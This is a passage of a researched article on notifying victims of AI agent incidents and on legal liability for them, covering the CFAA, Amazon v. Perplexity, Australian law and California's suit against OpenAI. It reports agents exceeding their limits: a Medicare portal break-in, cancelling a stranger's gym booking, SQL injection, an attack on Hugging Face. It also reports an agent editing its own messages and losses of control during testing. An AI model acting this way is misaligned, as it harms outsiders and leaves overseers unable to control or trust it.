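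In one of the first six reports, OpenAI disclosed an incident 11 months after it happened. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes how, in October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite it. The case is minor, and a prompt private notice to the hosting service would have mattered more than a quick public report.

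### What a useful notice contains

The recipient has to find the activity in its own logs, limit the damage and decide whom else to tell. A notice is useful if it includes:

- A plain statement that the sender's agent carried out the activity, so that staff don't mistake the notice for a tip about a possible flaw.
- The exact times, with the time zone, and the addresses and accounts the agent used. The Medicare break-in happened on 18 June by some accounts and on 19 June in Canberra, so a bare date could send an investigator to the wrong day's log.
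- What the agent read, changed, copied and left behind. OpenAI's email did this in part, listing program files and settings that the model had read and a small test file it had created.
- The flaw and any credentials involved, so that the owner can repair one and replace the others.
- Whether the activity has stopped, what the sender still doesn't know, and which records it is keeping.
- A named person who can answer questions immediately.

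The first notice doesn't have to be complete, and evidence can be lost if it is delayed. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check which records would still exist 90 days after an agent acted. The Medicare notice arrived on day 84, so a service that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had none left to compare with it. The firm also recommends keeping records that the agent cannot alter, because the agent in AISI's most serious case had edited its own public messages.

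The service usually has to tell its other customers what happened, because the agent's developer may not know who was affected. If an agent cancels someone's gym booking, for example, the developer may have only the booking number, but the gym knows whose booking it was.

### Duties to notify

Most established notification laws apply to whoever holds the data. Under the European Union's data protection law, for example, an organisation has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In a case like the Medicare break-in, where the developer knew what had happened but the portal's owner didn't, such a duty would fall on the owner. The duty might not apply at all if the agent reached no personal data.

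Some newer laws require AI developers to report incidents. California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, but defines such incidents mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A cancelled booking or a cluttered wiki probably wouldn't qualify under either law, and a report to a regulator doesn't by itself inform the website's owner.

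Australia is planning a broader requirement. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that on 10 November the government said it would make AI companies report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation it accepted only advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date.

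The Australian government wants to put an AI bill before parliament in 2027, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that their reporting is currently voluntary. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That should encourage reporting, provided the protection doesn't also cover the harm they report.

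A notification deadline that ran from the day of discovery would solve only part of the problem. Had OpenAI been required to notify Services Australia within three days of documenting the break-in, the notice would have arrived after 58 days instead of 84. To shorten the rest of the delay, developers would have to search their logs sooner, and a strict deadline could discourage them from looking. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. This could help if the experts were free to search the logs themselves.

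## Legal evidence: who answers for the damage

Someone who finds out whose agent harmed her still needs a legal claim against that person or company. Nobody can sue or prosecute the agent, because software is not a legal person. The crimes that most resemble these cases usually require a person who intended to gain access or knew he had no right to it. A burglar both breaks the window and intends to break it, but in the gym case the agent sent the cancellation and Bird learned of it afterwards, so a prosecutor might find nobody who had intended it.

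Courts have decided very little about AI agents, so most answers come from applying older law to new facts.

### The gym case under US law

The main US statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Bird's case is Australian and would probably never reach a US court, but American judges have argued for decades about what unauthorized access means. The CFAA's broadest offence covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and thereby obtains information. The computer must be "protected", which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet.

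| What a prosecutor must prove | Bird, the operator | Anthropic, the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a protected computer | Probably, through his agent and his own login | Probably not, if the user is the one who accesses the service |
| No authorization, or too little | Disputed, because no check blocked the cancellation | Matters only if Anthropic accessed the system |
| Intent | Weak for the cancellation | No sign of any |
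| Information obtained | Probably, since the agent read the waiting list | Possibly, since its model processed what the agent read |

The dispute over authorization goes back to *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person exceeds authorized access only by reaching files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, so the sergeant's bad purpose made no difference.

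Bird's membership gave access to the booking system, but the Supreme Court has left open whether only technical barriers limit such access or whether rules do too. If only technical barriers count, the agent did not exceed its authorised access, because the software had no barrier protecting other members' bookings. The missing check that made the harm possible would then also be Bird's best defence. If the gym's rules count too, a stranger's booking was off limits even though the software let the agent cancel it. This defence would be harder to make for the agents in Truffle's experiment, because SQL injection bypasses a restriction that the owner did build.

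Intent is hard to prove on either reading. Bird asked whether the agent could move him up the list, and when he learned how it had done so, he told it to put the person back. If he had told it to do the same again, a prosecutor would have a much better case. An operator also can't protect himself by choosing not to find out, since US courts can treat deliberate blindness to a likely fact as knowledge of it.

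The CFAA also punishes damage, which includes impairing the integrity of data. Some of its damage offences require no intent to cause damage, but those apply only to people who had no authorization at all, and Bird had a valid login.

A victim can also sue under the CFAA. The requirements include a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The gym's bill for an investigation might reach that figure, but one lost place in a class would not. The statute also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, so a victim can't use it to sue Anthropic for training its model carelessly.

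### Amazon v. Perplexity

The question of who "accesses" a website, the user or the company behind the software, has now come before a federal appeals court. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can log into a customer's account and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of entering accounts covertly and ignoring repeated requests to stop. According to Engadget, Amazon also says Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block Comet because agents don't look at advertisements.

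In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, overturned the ban on 4 August. It held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed against Perplexity under the CFAA. The judges wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

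Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, and the lawsuit can continue in the trial court in San Francisco.

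The ruling identifies the customer as the one using the site, but it does not settle whether her permission is enough when Amazon refuses her agent. Amazon could still close her account or argue that she broke its terms.

An earlier decision by the same court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), went against the company that made the tool. Power collected its users' Facebook data with their consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. The court held that the users' consent did not authorize Power to continue. The cases may differ because Power connected from its own computers, whereas Comet runs on the customer's. An agent that runs on a company's servers would be more like Power, so the August decision may not protect every kind of agent.

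When an agent causes accidental harm, the ruling suggests that the person who accessed the service is someone like Bird, who is also the person least likely to have intended the break-in. The ruling helps a developer much less when it runs its own agents. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, OpenAI had no customer to whom it could attribute the access, though a prosecutor would still have had to prove intent.

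### Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to access or modify restricted data without authorization. The prosecutor must prove that the person intended the access or change and knew it was unauthorized, a knowledge requirement more explicit than the CFAA's. Data count as restricted only if an access control system protects them, so the gym's missing check is again a problem. A person causes the access if his conduct substantially contributes to it. Bird might meet that test because he launched the agent, but launching it would not show that he knew about the cancellation. Unlike the CFAA, the offence does not give the victim a right to sue.

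Under the Code, a prosecutor can prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. That could matter if a developer kept rewarding a model for break-ins during training after its staff had noticed them. No court has applied this rule to the training of an AI model.

HeadTopics reports that the Medicare agent broke no current law. But the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so neither the police nor a court has tested that claim. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government was still considering in October whether the break-in had been illegal.

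The government may address the knowledge problem with a new offence. When it accepted the review's recommendations in November, it asked officials to consider making companies criminally liable for failing to prevent their AI from causing certain harms. Home Affairs minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Australia already has an offence like this for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty when someone acting for it pays a bribe, even if its directors knew nothing, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under a similar offence for AI, a company's liability would depend on whether its precautions were adequate rather than on what it knew.

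The plan targets companies that seriously neglect their duties, so it would probably not apply to Bird. Albanese described the Medicare break-in as minor, and HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for it. A planned regulator would be able to test models and impose penalties. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* says the measures also include compulsory evaluation of open models.

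UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the parliamentary committee wants companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to those models. The committee's final report was due on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

### What civil claims must prove

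A victim who wants compensation can often avoid the question of criminal intent. In a negligence claim, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and caused damage of a kind the law recognises. Since the gym case became public in August 2026, operators have found it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such harm. A bigger obstacle is that courts in the United States and Australia generally restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. The person who lost her place on the waiting list would probably have a better claim against the gym, if her membership contract promised to honour the list.

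Overloading a server can amount to trespass to goods, which means interfering with someone else's property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge used software that searched eBay's auctions about 100,000 times a day and sent up to 1.5% of the requests eBay received. A federal judge ordered the company to stop, partly because other companies might do the same and together slow the site down. That reasoning fits the earlier example of 200 booking agents, each of which sends only 0.5% of their combined requests.

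California's Supreme Court later limited such claims in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent six critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The court held, by four votes to three, that this was not trespass because the emails neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. The time staff lost dealing with the emails did not count. The owner of DseWiki could face the same objection in California, since he mainly lost hours of his own time.

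Product liability lets a person harmed by a defective product claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A new EU directive expressly includes software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules could help someone who has no access to a developer's logs.

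However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, so a gym could not recover for its altered booking records. A member who lost a place in a class would not have suffered any of the listed kinds of damage. The directive also would not cover an experimental model that its developer had never put on the market. It is therefore more likely to help someone who loses family photographs because an agent deleted them than most victims in the known cases.

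A website owner who sues a member for breach of the terms of use usually does not have to prove fault, which is a large advantage. If a member promised not to interfere with other people's bookings, he has broken that promise whether he or his agent interfered. But the owner must show that the defendant accepted the terms, and a developer with no account at the gym never did. The other customers normally can't enforce the terms. The damages are often too small to justify a lawsuit, so closing the member's account is the more practical remedy.

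### Agency law and its critics

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, who is often responsible for what the agent does. Lawyers developed these rules for people, so they don't automatically cover AI agents, despite the shared name. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, requires both sides to consent and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

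An employer is also liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job. But the employee must first have committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. If the rule did cover agents, it would have an odd effect, because an employer can escape liability when an employee pursues a venture of his own. An operator could therefore argue that he was less liable the further his agent strayed from its task.

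Some scholars would adapt the rules. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue that the law could treat a program as its operator's agent without first deciding whether it has a mind like ours. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to analyse problems such as an agent knowing more than its principal. But Kolt doubts that the usual solutions, including incentives and monitoring, will work well for systems that act so quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

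In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin instead propose holding AI systems to objective standards of behaviour and making the people and companies that build or use them responsible for meeting those standards. In the gym case, a court could then compare the cancellation with what a reasonable human assistant would have done, without having to decide whether the agent understood what it was doing. Few people would expect an assistant to remove a stranger from a list to see whether it was possible.

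Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposes that once computers are safer than people at a task, their performance should become the standard for people too. This standard works best where somebody can measure the error rate, as with driving. Nobody has a comparable rate for errands, and an agent might be more careful than most people on average but still do something that no sensible person would.

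### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit does not depend on proving that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. It is the first by a US state over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped, and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account gives this some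 support, since staff let an evaluation continue after an alarm in June. Even if OpenAI's monitoring was poor, the state would still have to show that its public statements were misleading.

The other claim is public nuisance, which usually means unreasonably interfering with something the public shares, such as by polluting a river. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that testing models unsafely is not worth the risk it creates for companies, public bodies and people online. California courts have stretched nuisance before, as in 2017, when an appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint inside people's homes, though it required proof that they had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. OpenAI will probably argue that a risk of future attacks is not yet an interference with anything,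 and that the past attacks harmed particular organisations, not the public at large.

California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this figure is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Bonta's public statement shortened the claim to "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The figure counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and nobody has confirmed 80 attacks. Some of the incidents may have had no outside victim, because the state also complains about agents that compromised OpenAI's own systems.

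The state also goes beyond the public evidence when its lawsuit refers to attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. It may mean the Medicare portal, but Australian officials have said that the portal holds no individual medical information.

California wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day searching its logs. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. In 2022, a California appeals court let stand about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on many thousands of misleading brochures and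 other marketing messages for surgical mesh.

KPBS says that the state also wants monetary damages, but the title of the lawsuit lists none. This matters to victims because civil penalties go to public authorities. The law also lets the court order the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, but this would not cover the hours a wiki's owner spent cleaning up, because OpenAI did not receive them.

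OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem and would keep working with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta. Bonta disputes that the company has cooperated and accuses it of answering subpoenas mainly with published material and redacted messages. Evidence that other companies have the same problem may help show what precautions were realistic, but it isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few other owners carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

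No court has ruled on either claim. On 22 November Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter, according to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, which mentions no further step in the case. A court may decide some related questions first in a suit that Florida filed in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The suit concerns ChatGPT's responses to its users, but a decision on whether strict liability applies to an AI model could matter to people harmed by an agent.

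### How liability would change precautions

OpenAI and the California Attorney General disagree about who should take precautions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that organisations should invest more in safeguards for their websites, Information Age reports. The Attorney General argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

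Both could be right about which precautions are worth taking. In the earlier example, 100,000 small services each lack a check that costs $500 to add. Suppose the expected loss of $2,000 per service, or $200 million in total, includes what customers lose. Suppose also that the checks would prevent 90% of that loss, and that developers could spend $8 million on training that halves whatever loss remains. The figures are invented.

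| Precaution | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Training only | $8 million | $100 million | $108 million |
| Checks only | $50 million | $20 million | $70 million |
| Both | $58 million | $10 million | $68 million |

If developers had to pay for all the harm, whatever the owners had done, they would train their models better. But owners would expect full compensation and have no financial reason to add the check, so the total would be $108 million. If owners had to bear the harm themselves and compensate their customers, they would add the check, but developers would have no reason to spend $8 million for other people's benefit, so the total would be $70 million.

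Total costs are lowest when both developers and owners take precautions. A court could encourage this by holding developers liable unless the owner had skipped a basic check, in which case she would bear the loss. The owner would then spend $500 to avoid a $1,000 loss, and developers would spend $8 million to save $10 million. Her customers could claim from either party, and the owner and developer could argue about how to divide the bill.

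The case for making the developer or operator pay is strongest for a site like DseWiki, whose owner had no missing check to add.

Operators control an agent's instructions and the number of errands it runs, but an individual like Bird has fewer ways to limit an agent than a company with thousands of agents. Liability might lead someone like him to buy insurance or choose a more cautious product, but only if he knew about the risk and could compare products.

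The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how often people use agents. Suppose an errand is expected to cost outsiders two cents even when the operator takes every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law a careful operator pays none of that, so he may send an agent on an errand worth one cent to him. Under strict liability he would send it only if the errand was worth more than two cents to him. The harm from one errand is trivial, but ten million errands would cost outsiders $200,000.

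Holding developers liable would affect the most agents at once, because one change in training reaches every customer. It could also make agents give up too easily, since a developer would pay for harm but owe nothing when an overcautious agent abandoned a useful task. Instead of changing the training, a developer might require customers by contract to repay any damages, which would move the cost back to operators who can't retrain the model. Such a contract would not help OpenAI in the Medicare case, where it was both developer and operator.
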